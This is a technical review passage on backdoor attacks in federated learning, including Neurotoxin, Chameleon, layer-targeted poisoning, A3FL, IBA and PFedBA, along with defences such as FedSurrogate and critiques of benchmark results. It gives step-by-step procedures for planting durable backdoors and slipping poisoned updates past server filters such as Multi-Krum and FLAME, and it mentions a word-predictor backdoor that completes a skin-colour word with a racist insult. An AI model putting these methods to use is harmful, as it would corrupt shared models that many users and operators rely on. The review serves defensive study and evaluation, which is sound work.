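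The results for FoolsGold, which penalises similar updates, are limited evidence that the distributed attack is better concealed than the central one. By round 30 on MNIST, the ASR was 91.55 per cent for the distributed attack and 2.91 per cent for the central one. Yet FoolsGold had given the central attacker an average weight of 1.00, so it had not caught that client. It gave each distributed client about the same weight, for a total of 3.98. On the other three datasets, it penalised the distributed clients more heavily, giving them lower weights on average than the central attacker. Xie and colleagues attribute the distributed attack's success to its larger total weight.

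The distributed attack also did better under Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but neither attack did well on the loan data or MNIST. Under Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum, the distributed attack did better only on CIFAR-10.

When the number of attackers is equal, there is little evidence that splitting the trigger conceals the attack better. Lian and colleagues compared split and whole triggers with four compromised clients each. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum accepted 3.6 per cent of the split-trigger updates and 5.2 per cent of the whole-trigger updates, and the final ASR was 3.0 per cent for the split trigger and 9.4 per cent for the whole one. FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data, also accepted slightly fewer of the split-trigger updates. In the BackFed benchmark, each of six detection methods caught at least as large a share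 of split-trigger updates as of fixed-pattern updates on CIFAR-10.

### The contradiction in BackFed

Dao and colleagues compromised 10 per cent of the clients in both attacks, selected clients at random, and gave the assembled trigger as many pixels as the fixed pattern. The table shows the ASR in per cent over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10: fixed pattern | CIFAR-10: split pattern | Handwritten characters: fixed pattern | Handwritten characters: split pattern |
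|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 0.2 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 61.6 | 99.4 | 0.1 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 66.9 | 0.2 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 23.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Splitting the trigger weakened the attack under plain averaging and most of the other aggregation rules, including the two that the 2020 paper had reported it could evade.

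Dao and colleagues blame the way the server selects clients. In the repeated attack of 2020, the global model received all four pieces in every round. If four of 100 clients are compromised and the server draws ten at random each round, it selects all four together about once in 18,700 rounds. The pieces usually arrive separately, so honest updates can weaken one before the next arrives. Dao and colleagues report that the ASR and lifespan rose again when they restored the original conditions, but they give no figures.

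This explanation is probably incomplete. Xie and colleagues varied the interval between the staged updates, and on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, gaps of 1 to 50 rounds made little difference. Sending all four enlarged updates in the same round ruined the main task. But those updates were a hundred times their natural size, so their effect may have lasted longer than that of the ordinary-sized updates in a repeated attack.

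The result on handwritten characters is even harder to explain by client selection. The server draws 30 clients per round, so about three are compromised on average, and only 4 per cent of rounds have none. An ASR of 0.2 per cent suggests that the model never learned the pieces of the trigger. Lian and colleagues saw similar failures in small convolutional networks when compromised clients made only two passes over their data. With four or six passes, the split trigger worked in at least four of five runs. The character recogniser in BackFed is also a small convolutional network, so its compromised clients may have trained too little on a faint trigger.

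### Separating the split from the extra clients

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed and coordinated attacks and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same compromised clients. They ran that comparison themselves, as part of 875 training runs. They tested three setups: one client using the whole trigger, four clients each using the whole trigger, and four clients each using one piece. In the main tests, the server drew ten of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds.

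Going from one client to four raised the ASR in every run of the main experiment, by an average of 8 to 65 percentage points depending on the task. Splitting the trigger among the same four clients had a smaller effect once both versions had enough local training. With the original layout on CIFAR-10, the split trigger's ASR was almost as high as the whole trigger's at the end of the attack, but 10 to 17 points lower after 100 honest rounds. These clients were also selected at random, so random selection alone doesn't defeat a split trigger.

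Lian and colleagues also repeated the staged attack on CIFAR-10, with updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, the four clients with one piece each retained 8.5 points more ASR than a central attacker who had acted once, which agrees with the 2020 result. But four clients with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more than that attacker, and a single client that acted four times came within 6.1 points of those four clients. The comparison with four whole-trigger clients also avoids the objection Xie and colleagues raised, since each client acts only once.

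The layout of the pieces can affect how well the attack works. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the four corners of the image, the split trigger beat the whole one by 16.6 points after 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues had earlier found that the attack failed with corner placement. They suggested that convolutional networks, which examine small neighbourhoods, could not combine pieces so far apart. Xie and colleagues used enlarged updates, while Lian and colleagues used ordinary ones. Nobody has established whether this explains the disagreement.

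### Structure-aware attacks and random selection

Newer distributed attacks change the trigger and the coordination between clients. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, replace the bars with a faint fractal pattern, which repeats at several scales. They argue that networks with shortcut connections between layers preserve such patterns better than other networks do. Their attack scores each client by the ratio

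structural compatibility = response to the fractal pattern / response to an ordinary fixed pattern

where the response measures how strongly the pattern affects the client's model. The attacker prefers clients with high scores and a large weight in the server's average. The attack grows stronger over time, and in each round the compromised clients that the server has selected divide the planned strength among themselves. All of them use the fractal pattern, so the attack shares out the work without cutting up the trigger.

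The tests select ten of 100 clients at random each round. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 89.2 per cent for ResNet-18, which has shortcut connections, and 76.0 per cent for a vision transformer. Choosing clients without the compatibility score reduced the ResNet-18 figure to 68.3 per cent. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports the same 89.2 per cent at two different poisoning levels and its conclusion describes another attack with other results. Lian and colleagues note that the paper does not state what share of the clients was compromised. The scoring also relies on the server sending sample images to clients, a step that is not part of FedAvg and that an attacker could not arrange. The paper acknowledges that random participation can interrupt the attack.

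Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ADCA*, keep the split trigger but let the compromised clients pool their models between rounds. Each compromised client then starts the next round from the pooled model instead of the global one, so honest updates do less to erase the backdoor. The attack targets image encoders trained on unlabelled data and reached an ASR of 86 to 97 per cent, compared with 56 to 65 per cent for DBA. As in the 2020 experiments, placing the pieces at the corners lowered the ASR.

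Selection was also random in the main tests of *ADCA*, but it barely restricted the attacker. Five of the 25 clients were compromised and the server drew ten per round, so an average of two took part and only about 6 per cent of rounds had none. Random selection would restrict the attacker far more in a large deployment, and pooling models or choosing better clients cannot make the server select the compromised clients sooner. With four compromised clients among 100 and ten drawn per round, it takes about 20 rounds on average for all four to be selected. With four compromised phones among ten million and 1,000 drawn per round, it takes about 21,000 rounds, by which time honest training may have removed the first piece. The attacker could shorten the wait by infecting more phones and giving each piece to many of them, but those phones could also carry the whole trigger.

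## Storing the backdoor in a small part of the model: Neurotoxin and layer-targeted attacks

Honest clients keep training after an attacker leaves, and their updates gradually remove most backdoors. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang and colleagues made some backdoors last six times as long by avoiding the weights that honest clients change most. Later attacks changed only the layers a backdoor depends on, so the whole update stayed close to honest ones and passed the server's checks. Other researchers have reproduced the layer attack, though a 2026 defence stops it. The durability results depend more than the layer attack results on test conditions that favour the attacker.

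### Why backdoors fade

Zhang and colleagues explain how a model forgets a backdoor using an example that depends on a single weight. The attacker raises the weight, and honest clients may lower it in any later round. If each round had a 5 per cent chance of undoing the change, the backdoor would have a roughly even chance of surviving 14 rounds. At 1 per cent, that would rise to 69 rounds. Real backdoors depend on many weights and fade more gradually, but they too should last longer in weights that honest clients seldom change. Timing also matters, since backdoors inserted late in training outlasted those inserted early in the 2018 Reddit runs.

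The server's learning rate, η, also affects how quickly the model forgets a backdoor. Dao and colleagues tested a fixed pixel patch on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. With a high η, the model learned the backdoor faster and also lost it faster once the attack stopped, because each round's updates changed the model more. At η = 0.1, the model learned and lost the backdoor more slowly. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

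### Avoiding the busiest weights

In neural network training, a small number of weights usually account for most of the length of the combined honest update. Neurotoxin avoids those weights:

1. The compromised client works out how much each weight of the global model changed in the previous round.
2. It marks the k per cent of weights that changed most.
3. It trains on poisoned data, but sets the gradient to zero for the marked weights at every step, so they stay where they were.
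4. It keeps the update within the server's length limit and sends it.

In FedAvg, the server sends clients the global model rather than the combined update, so the attacker needs two consecutive global models for the first step. The method also assumes that the weights that changed most in the last round will change most in the next.

A model with six weights shows the effect. Suppose the attacker marks the two that changed most.

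| Weight | Honest change in the last round | Ordinary attack's change | Neurotoxin's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 3 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 4 | −0.40 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.03 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 6 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Weights 1 and 4 account for more than 99 per cent of the squared length of the honest update. If the attacker's changes enter the global model in full and the next honest round repeats the last one, the ordinary attack's two largest changes reverse direction: −0.30 at weight 1 becomes +0.20, and +0.25 at weight 4 becomes −0.15. Its changes to the other four weights become +0.18, +0.11, −0.17 and +0.11, close to what the attacker wanted. Neurotoxin made only those four changes, so nearly all of its update survives.

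Deleting two changes from a finished update could break the backdoor. Neurotoxin instead blocks the weights during training, so the remaining weights can learn the backdoor. It blocks very few weights in real networks. The best results on Reddit came from blocking 1 to 5 per cent, which leaves at least 95 per cent available to the attacker. The backdoor's part of the model is therefore small only in the sense that honest training makes little use of it.

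### Lifespans in the original tests

Zhang and colleagues included one compromised client among the ten participants in every attack round, and the server clipped every update as tightly as it could without slowing honest training. The Reddit experiment used an LSTM word predictor and 8,000 clients. Lifespans are measured in rounds, with the usual threshold of 50 per cent.

| Test | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
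|---|---|---|
| Reddit, insults about nationalities, 40 attack rounds | 11 | 67 |
| The same, 80 attack rounds | 44 | 197 |
| The same, 100 attack rounds | 55 | 235 |
| Reddit, three-word trigger, 80 attack rounds | 78 | 123 |
| Reddit, one-word trigger, 80 attack rounds | 32 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10, one class labelled as another | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100, one class labelled as another | 943 | 1,723 |

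For CIFAR-10, an appendix table gives Neurotoxin a lifespan of 405 instead of 279, possibly because it blocked a different share of the weights.

The one-word trigger was a skin colour, which the model completed with a racist insult. Honest clients use such words so often that their updates soon overwrite an ordinary backdoor attached to them, which left Neurotoxin more room to improve durability than with the longer trigger. Neurotoxin helped least in GPT-2, a much larger language model, and in a film-review classifier, where ordinary backdoors faded so slowly that it made little difference.

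Blocking too many weights shortened the backdoor's lifespan. With 45 per cent blocked, the lifespans for three sets of Reddit triggers were 6, 1 and 16 rounds, compared with 44, 78 and 124 for the ordinary attack. The attacker could not train the backdoor well enough in the time available using only the remaining weights.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how sharply the backdoor's loss curves around the attacked CIFAR-10 model. In the direction where it curves most, the curvature was 899 for the ordinary attack and 210 for Neurotoxin. A small disturbance in that direction would therefore raise the backdoor's loss about a quarter as much with Neurotoxin, which is consistent with its backdoor lasting longer.

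The method reduces accuracy on the main task. On Reddit, accuracy fell by at most about a third of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 67.5 to 62.3 per cent by the end of the attack, while the ordinary attack left it at 65.2 per cent. Accuracy later rose above its starting level in both cases, because the model had not finished learning the main task.

Random noise is a natural defense against Neurotoxin because it disturbs all weights equally, including those that honest clients barely change. When the server added a little noise, the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor on one set of Reddit triggers fell from 70 to 41 rounds, while the ordinary attack's fell from 17 to 13. A server can also apply only the largest changes in the combined update. This removes many of the changes that Neurotoxin relies on, but in the Reddit test it only weakened the attack.

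The participation schedule favoured the attacker. If 1 per cent of clients were compromised and the server drew ten at random each round, 40 appearances would take about 400 rounds, with many honest rounds in between. When the attacker took part in only every other round, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 51. But in a larger test, with one compromised client among 100 in each of 150 attack rounds, the lifespan was 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary attack.

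### Moving the poisoned images away from their neighbours

In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) looked to the honest clients' images, rather than the weights, to explain why models forget backdoors. They trained a model to label cars in front of a striped wall as birds, then removed certain images from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer without ordinary cars and faded faster without birds. Removing other classes made little difference.

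Ordinary car images interfere with the backdoor because they look like the poisoned images but have a different label, so training on them pushes the model back towards classifying striped-wall cars as "car". Training on bird images helps the backdoor because they have the attacker's label. If the model represents striped-wall cars much as it represents birds, each honest client that trains on birds reinforces the backdoor.

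Chameleon is designed to produce such a representation in two stages. The compromised client first trains all of the network except its final classifier with a contrastive loss, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. Since the poisoned cars are labelled "bird", they move towards the birds and away from the other cars. The client then freezes this part of the network and trains the classifier. A factor β is meant to give extra weight to images with the attacker's label, but the printed formula puts it inside a logarithm, where it only adds a constant and cannot affect training. Changing β did affect the experimental results, so the code presumably places it elsewhere.

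On CIFAR-10, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds for the striped wall and 264 for racing stripes. The best of three other attacks, one of which was Neurotoxin, lasted 283 and 70 rounds. The attacker had taken part in 230 consecutive rounds. In a test on CIFAR-100, where the backdoor made the model label bicycles on a black background as castles, Chameleon lasted 661 rounds and the ordinary attack 133. Neurotoxin, which was meant to improve on the ordinary attack, lasted 112.

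The ranking also depended on how unevenly the data were spread. When Dai and Li lowered α from 0.9 to 0.5 in the CIFAR-100 test, Chameleon's lifespan fell to 261 and Neurotoxin's rose to 230. With the striped-wall trigger and a threshold of 40 per cent, moving from ResNet-18 to the deeper ResNet-34 cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 221 rounds to 7 and Chameleon's from 1,120 to 567.

### Shared data and reused test images

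Dao and colleagues ran Neurotoxin and Chameleon on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the same poisoned dataset on every compromised client and once with different poisoned data on each. Both attacks were less effective and less durable with different data. An attacker could copy one dataset to every compromised client, but the original Neurotoxin and Chameleon results do not apply to an attacker who uses whatever data each client holds.

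Their explanation is that different data lead the clients to attack different weights, so together they change more of the model, including weights that honest clients use. This fits Chameleon, in which every client trains its own representation. It fits Neurotoxin less well, because the published method chooses the blocked weights from the last change to the global model, which is the same for every client. The explanation would apply if each client instead used its own data to estimate which weights to block.

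Dao and colleagues also report that Neurotoxin's original experiments used the same poisoned dataset for training and testing. The image lifespans may therefore reflect how long the backdoor worked on the photographs used in training, and give little evidence about new ones. Since the ordinary attack was tested the same way, the comparison between the two attacks is more reliable than either lifespan alone. The image tests without edge cases were also narrow, because the attacker relabelled images from only one class, while most other studies use triggers that work on every class.

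### Dark scenes in surveillance video

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of quiet weights to video. Four agencies used 1,900 surveillance videos to train a shared model to tell crimes from normal scenes. One compromised agency relabelled its footage of crimes in dark scenes as normal, so darkness became the trigger. It trained on this data, kept only the changes to the 5 to 25 per cent of weights that had moved least, and enlarged those changes by half. Neurotoxin does nearly the opposite, since it blocks changes to a few busy weights and uses all the others.

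All four agencies took part in every round, and the compromised one held 38 per cent of the training videos. Kaur and colleagues compared intermittent poisoning with poisoning in every round of the attack. Under plain averaging, intermittent attacks reached an average peak ASR of 56.7 per cent and lowered main accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Continuous attacks reached 77.1 per cent but lowered main accuracy by 7.5 points, a drop that a server would notice more easily.

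The paper's headline durability figure of 336 rounds counts every round after the attack in which the ASR was at least 25 per cent, consecutive or not. At the usual threshold of 50 per cent, the count for the same intermittent attacks is two or three rounds. In one configuration, the ASR was at least 25 per cent in 312 rounds, yet the paper also reports that it settled below 25 per cent after 58 rounds. Both can be true only if the second figure describes an average over a window of rounds. An ASR that hovered around 23 per cent, with the reported 6-point variation, would reach 25 per cent about as often as the count of 312 implies.

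The durability figures include some crimes in dark scenes that a model with no backdoor would also miss. The results also don't show that it helped to choose weights that benign updates change little, because all 20 configurations used a mask. The results are evidence that a lighting condition can serve as a trigger, but only weak evidence that the backdoor lasts.

### Finding the layers that carry the backdoor

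A durable backdoor is of little use if the server rejects the update that carries it. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, looked for the layers that a backdoor depends on. They trained a small image network on clean data, trained a copy of it on poisoned data, and exchanged layers between the two. Replacing most layers of the backdoored model with clean ones left the backdoor working, but replacing the weights of the first fully connected layer disabled it. Copying the backdoored model's weights for that layer alone into the clean model was enough to create the backdoor there.

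A compromised client can run the same test on its own data:

1. It trains a clean model from the current global model, and then a backdoored model from the clean one.
2. It replaces one layer of the backdoored model at a time with the clean version and records how far the ASR falls.
3. It ranks the layers by that fall.
4. Starting from the top of the ranking, it copies backdoored layers into the clean model until the ASR reaches a chosen fraction of the backdoored model's ASR.

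The last step identifies backdoors that depend on several layers together. The critical layers tend to be deep ones, which combine simple features such as edges into whole objects.

### Why the update resembles honest ones

In the layer-wise poisoning attack, the client submits backdoored weights in the critical layers and clean weights everywhere else. The squared distances that Multi-Krum compares add up over the layers. Suppose a network has 20 layers and poisoned training moves each one a distance of 1 from the honest average. The whole update is then √20, or about 4.5, from that average. If the client poisons only two layers, the distance is √2, or about 1.4.

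Zhuang and colleagues reduce the distance further by averaging the clean models of all the compromised clients. If ten models differ from the honest centre in independent ways, their average lies only about a third as far from it as each of them does. The critical layers are then a mixture:

submitted layer = λ · backdoored layer + (1 − λ) · average clean layer

for λ between 0 and 1. The client also tries out the server's filter at home, using the clean models as stand-ins for honest updates, and gives up critical layers until its own update passes.

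A critical layer can hold most of a model's weights. Based on the dimensions listed in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026), the critical layer of the small image network holds more than 98 per cent of its weights, so leaving the other layers clean can hardly have hidden the attack. The mixing matters more, which is consistent with the attack working best on this network at λ = 0.5 and Multi-Krum detecting it once λ exceeded 0.7. On ResNet-18, however, the attack worked best with undiluted backdoored layers.

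Zhuang and colleagues compromised ten of 100 clients, with ten clients taking part in each round. On ResNet-18 with non-IID CIFAR-10 data, Multi-Krum accepted 93 per cent of the attack's updates and only 34 per cent of the honest ones. When the attacker poisoned every layer, it accepted 3 per cent of the malicious updates and 44 per cent of the honest ones. Without the averaging and the trial runs, Multi-Krum still accepted 52 per cent of the malicious updates and the ASR fell only from 91 to 88 per cent, so having about half the updates accepted was evidently enough to maintain the backdoor.

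The choice of layers matters for the backdoor's success, but not for passing the filter. When the attacker poisoned non-critical layers on VGG-19, a larger image network, the clustering filter FLAME accepted 98.5 per cent of the updates, but the ASR was only 3.4 per cent. Poisoning the same number of critical layers raised the ASR to 83.9 per cent. The gap was smaller on ResNet-18, where the ASR was 46.5 per cent with non-critical layers and 89.9 per cent with critical ones, so the backdoor was less concentrated in that network.

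The attacker needs a different method against the robust learning rate, which reverses the server's step for weights on which too few clients agree. The attacker can submit the opposite of the change it wants in the critical layers, so that the server reverses it into the intended change. This raised the average ASR on the small network from zero to 66 per cent. It failed on the two larger networks because the server did not reverse the updates to the relevant weights, but the ordinary layer attack already worked on those networks.

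The layer attack still requires the attacker to participate repeatedly. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail as a single-shot attack, which enlarges the malicious update a hundredfold, if the server checks distances strictly.

### The layer attack of 2026

Layers trained in one network may not work well in another, because each layer depends on the output of the earlier ones. The layer smoothing attack of Foroughi and colleagues follows the earlier attack but adds a repair step. After inserting the backdoored layers into the clean model, the client freezes all the others and trains the inserted ones a little longer on poisoned data.

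On VGG-19 under Multi-Krum, the new attack reached an ASR of 88.08 per cent with a main accuracy of 82.23 per cent. In the same table, the earlier layer attack reached an ASR of 56.81 per cent with a main accuracy of 69.37 per cent. This is the paper's largest improvement against any defence, partly because the earlier attack did poorly. The following table adds the average ASR that Zhuang and colleagues reported for their own attack with the same networks, data and share of compromised clients.

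| Network and server's rule | Earlier attack, original paper (%) | Earlier attack, 2026 paper (%) | New attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, Multi-Krum | 75.9 | 56.8 | 88.1 |
| VGG-19, FLAME | 60.7 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-18, Multi-Krum | 90.1 | 84.2 | 92.0 |
| ResNet-18, FLAME | 90.2 | 82.1 | 97.0 |
| Small network, Multi-Krum | 74.9 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| Small network, FLAME | 74.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

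The earlier attack's results differ between the two papers by as much as 32 percentage points, which is more than the new attack's lead in any row. Foroughi and colleagues label their results as the best run, while the original figures are averages of five runs. But many of their figures for ordinary poisoning and the distributed attack are identical to the earlier averages, so their table seems to mix best runs with averages. The main accuracy of 82.23 per cent under Multi-Krum is also odd, because it is almost six points higher than the same attack's accuracy under plain averaging, and Multi-Krum normally lowers accuracy. The repair step may well help, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

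The papers also differ on how often the attacker must search for critical layers, which is slow. Zhuang and colleagues found that searching only in the first round cut the ASR to 37.9 per cent on ResNet-18. Foroughi and colleagues found little loss from searching less often, though they still repeated the search at intervals.

Attacks that imitate honest updates may still leave traces in an update's frequencies. In *TASER*, Huang and Yang (2026) treat an update as a signal and split it into frequencies, as audio compression does with sound. In their tests, an attack that imitated honest updates concentrated its energy in the middle frequencies. Their defence, designed for drones that train together without a central server, keeps only the frequencies that matter to the main task. They report an ASR below 20 per cent. One reason for caution is that the frequencies depend on the order of the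 weights in the network, which is largely arbitrary.

### FedSurrogate: inspecting the layers where clients disagree

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, turned the concentration of backdoors in a few layers into a defence. The server cannot find the critical layers by swapping, because it doesn't know the trigger and so cannot measure the ASR. It looks for disagreement instead. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

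d(ℓ) = the average, over all pairs of clients i and j, of 1 − cos(uᵢ(ℓ), uⱼ(ℓ))

where uᵢ(ℓ) is the part of client i's update that belongs to the layer and cos is the cosine of the angle between two such parts. Compromised clients pull the critical layers towards the backdoor and honest clients do not, so d should be high there. The server picks the five layers with the highest values and groups the clients by those layers alone. Millions of ordinary weights then no longer drown out the difference.

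The largest group becomes the trusted set. A second check, which accumulates evidence over many rounds, removes suspicious clients from this set and readmits honest ones that the grouping excluded. The paper states that honest clients get high scores in this check, but its algorithm removes high-scoring clients and readmits low-scoring ones.

When FedSurrogate finally judges an update malicious, it replaces the update's critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client, keeps the remaining layers, and gives the result a weight of 0.3 in the average. This preserves some of what the client learned about the main task, which is useful if the server has flagged an honest client.

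Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate with 20 clients, four of them compromised, on four image datasets with α = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut Neurotoxin's ASR from 99.5 per cent under plain averaging to 2.1 per cent, but it also lowered main accuracy from 89.7 to 86.9 per cent. Across the main tests, which also covered ordinary and distributed triggers, FedSurrogate kept the ASR at or below about 2.1 per cent and wrongly flagged at most 9.1 per cent of honest clients. FLAME kept the ASR about as low but flagged nearly a third of honest clients.

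Clients using the layer attack of Zhuang and colleagues were harder to separate from honest ones. On CIFAR-10, FedSurrogate held the attack's ASR to 1.1 per cent but wrongly flagged 16.4 per cent of honest clients, or two to three of the 16 in each round. On CIFAR-100, the ASR was 0.2 per cent and FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of honest clients. The tests did not include the layer smoothing attack.

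Abacha and colleagues also designed two attacks in which the attacker knows the defence and trains the backdoored layers to point in the same direction as clean ones. Neither exceeded an ASR of 2.6 per cent. The results table does not show how well these attacks do against plain averaging, so the low ASR may be partly due to weak attacks rather than the defence. The paper notes that leaving most layers clean limited one of them.

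The defence failed when compromised clients approached a majority. The ASR stayed below 1.6 per cent with up to 35 per cent of clients compromised, then rose to 15 per cent with 40 per cent compromised and to 75 per cent with 45 per cent. Infrequent participation is the more serious problem for a large network of phones. Every client took part in every round of these tests, which gave the server a long history for each one, but a phone selected once in thousands of rounds has almost no history to judge. The server must also see each update separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

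## Triggers optimised against the current model: A3FL and IBA

Neurotoxin and the layer attacks select which weights to change but leave the trigger as it is. A3FL and IBA, both published in 2023, adjust the trigger as well. The attacker searches for a change to the image that already tends to make the current global model predict the target class. The model then has less to learn, so its weights need to change less. Under plain averaging, A3FL and IBA were the most successful attacks on colour photographs in the BackFed benchmark. However, some of that success would also occur with an unpoisoned model, and the published results do not show how much.

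### Fitting the trigger to the model

A conventional backdoor attack solves one optimisation problem. The trigger δ is fixed, and the compromised client looks for weights w that give ordinary images their correct label y and triggered images the attacker's label y′. An optimised trigger adds a second problem inside the first:

δ* = the trigger that minimises ℓ(Gₜ; x ⊕ δ, y′)

w* = the weights that minimise ℓ(w; x, y) + ℓ(w; x ⊕ δ*, y′)

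Here ℓ is the classification loss, averaged over the client's images, and x ⊕ δ is an image with the trigger added. In the first line, the weights stay fixed and gradient descent changes the trigger's pixels, within limits on the trigger's size or strength. Attackers make adversarial examples the same way. In the second line, the trigger stays fixed and the client trains as in any other poisoning attack.

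The better the optimised trigger already works on the current model, the less training has to change the model. With the standard classification loss, the gradient on the target label's score for a triggered image has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. An arbitrary patch might start at p = 0.01, which gives a gradient of 0.99. If optimising the patch raises p to 0.9, the gradient falls to 0.1. *Attack of the Tails* had made a related theoretical point by deriving backdoors from adversarial examples.

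### A3FL: training against a model that unlearns the trigger

Two slightly earlier attacks, CerP and F3BA, also optimised their triggers. In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found that these triggers worked on the compromised client's own model but lost much of their effect once the server averaged the updates. F3BA's ASR was 100 per cent on the local model from the start, but less than 20 per cent on the global model for the first few rounds.

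An attacker would like to fit the trigger to the next global model, but cannot predict it without the honest clients' data and the server's aggregation rule. A3FL prepares for a bad case instead, in which someone knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it:

1. The compromised client makes a copy, G′, of the global model Gₜ.
2. It adjusts the trigger so that both Gₜ and G′ give the attacker's label.
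3. It trains G′ for one step to give triggered images their correct labels.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, then poisons part of its data with the finished trigger, trains its local model and sends the update.

The trigger therefore minimises

ℓ(Gₜ; x ⊕ δ, y′) + λ · ℓ(G′; x ⊕ δ, y′)

The weight λ shrinks as G′ moves away from Gₜ, because a copy that had fully unlearned the trigger would make the first term hard to reduce. G′ stays on the attacker's device. It is a harsher test of the trigger than the honest clients' training, because those clients never see the trigger.

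The main tests used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients. The server selected ten clients in each round, and the attack lasted 100 rounds. With one compromised client and a server that clipped updates, A3FL reached an ASR of 99.75 per cent, while the best of four other attacks reached 13.9 per cent. The server would have selected that client only about ten times during the attack. With five compromised clients, A3FL's ASR was still above 80 per cent 1,000 rounds after the attack ended. Main accuracy fell by at most 0.28 percentage points under any of the server rules listed.

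The unlearning copy accounts for only part of this success. Zhang, Jia and colleagues removed it in a test with 20 compromised clients and plain averaging, and the ASR at the end of the attack was 100 per cent with or without it. After 500 further rounds, the ASR was 93.4 per cent without the copy and 97.7 per cent with it, and after 1,000 rounds it was 69.0 per cent without and 84.7 per cent with. Even a trigger fitted only to the current model therefore had a lifespan of at least 1,000 rounds.

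This weakens the paper's claim that earlier attacks did badly because they did not account for how the global model would change. A3FL does not account for this either when λ is zero, yet under norm clipping the choice of λ changed the ASR by only about half a percentage point. These results fit better with the paper's other explanation, that the earlier attacks kept their local models too close to the global one.

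### IBA: a different change for every image

A3FL puts the same patch on every image. *IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second neural network, called a generator, to produce a separate pattern of small changes for each image. The triggered image is x + g(x), where g(x) is the generator's output for image x, and no pixel may change by more than a bound ε. The changes can cover the whole picture, so a defence that searches for a small patch, such as Neural Cleanse, is unlikely to find them.

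The attack has two phases. In the first, the compromised client trains its classifier honestly and sends a clean update, but also trains the generator to fool that classifier. Once the generator succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the second phase starts, and the client trains the classifier on both ordinary and triggered images. It also retrains the generator every 20 to 50 rounds to keep up with the global model. The client can also limit the length of its update and, like Neurotoxin, confine the changes to weights that ordinary training seldom alters.

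During the second phase, ε shrinks by 0.1 per cent per round, from 0.3 towards a minimum of 0.05, which it would take about 1,800 rounds to reach. The main experiments lasted 500 rounds, so ε would still have been at least 0.18 when they ended. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel could then change by 18 per cent of the full brightness range. Nguyen and colleagues describe changes below 0.01 as usually invisible on handwritten digits. Unless their tests used a tighter bound than this schedule, the triggers behind the main results were more visible than the minimum ε suggests.

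The tests had 200 clients, and one compromised client took part every ten rounds. Under FedAvg, IBA's ASR was 87.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, 99.1 per cent on MNIST and 94.2 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, and main accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues also compared IBA's durability with that of the distributed attack, which used four compromised clients while IBA used one. In the 250 rounds after the attackers left, IBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.5 to 83.2 per cent, while the distributed attack's fell from 69.6 to 42.6 per cent.

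### PFedBA: surviving personalisation

In personalised federated learning, each client adapts the shared model to its own data, for example by training it a little longer locally. Some methods share only part of the network and keep each client's remaining layers private. Honest clients personalise with clean data, which could remove a backdoor. *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces PFedBA, an attack designed to survive personalisation.

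PFedBA chooses a trigger for which the backdoor task and the main task pull the weights in the same direction. Let g be the gradient of the main task's loss and b the gradient of the backdoor's loss, both with respect to the weights. An honest client moves the weights by −s · g, where s is a small step size, and this changes the backdoor's loss to approximately

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − s · (g · b)

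Each honest training step weakens the backdoor if g and b point in opposite directions (g · b is negative), has almost no effect on it if they are perpendicular, and strengthens it if they point the same way. PFedBA therefore adjusts the trigger to minimise the distance between g and b. In the first round of the attack, it starts by finding a trigger that tends to make the still clean model predict the attacker's label.

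Lyu and colleagues tested ten personalisation methods on four datasets, with 10 per cent of clients compromised, and measured the ASR on the honest clients' personalised models. PFedBA's ASR exceeded 80 per cent in all 40 combinations. When clients personalised the shared model by training it further on their own CIFAR-10 images, PFedBA reached 98.7 per cent, compared with 64.3 per cent for CerP and 47.3 per cent for Neurotoxin. Its trigger was a fairly large 8-by-8 patch in the centre of a 32-by-32 image, where it could hide part of the object.

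Personalisation did not reliably defend against simpler attacks either. After the same further local training, poisoning with an unoptimised trigger still reached 82.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 92.7 per cent on network traffic from household devices. It reached 49.6 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, so the protection depended heavily on the data.

### Results in BackFed

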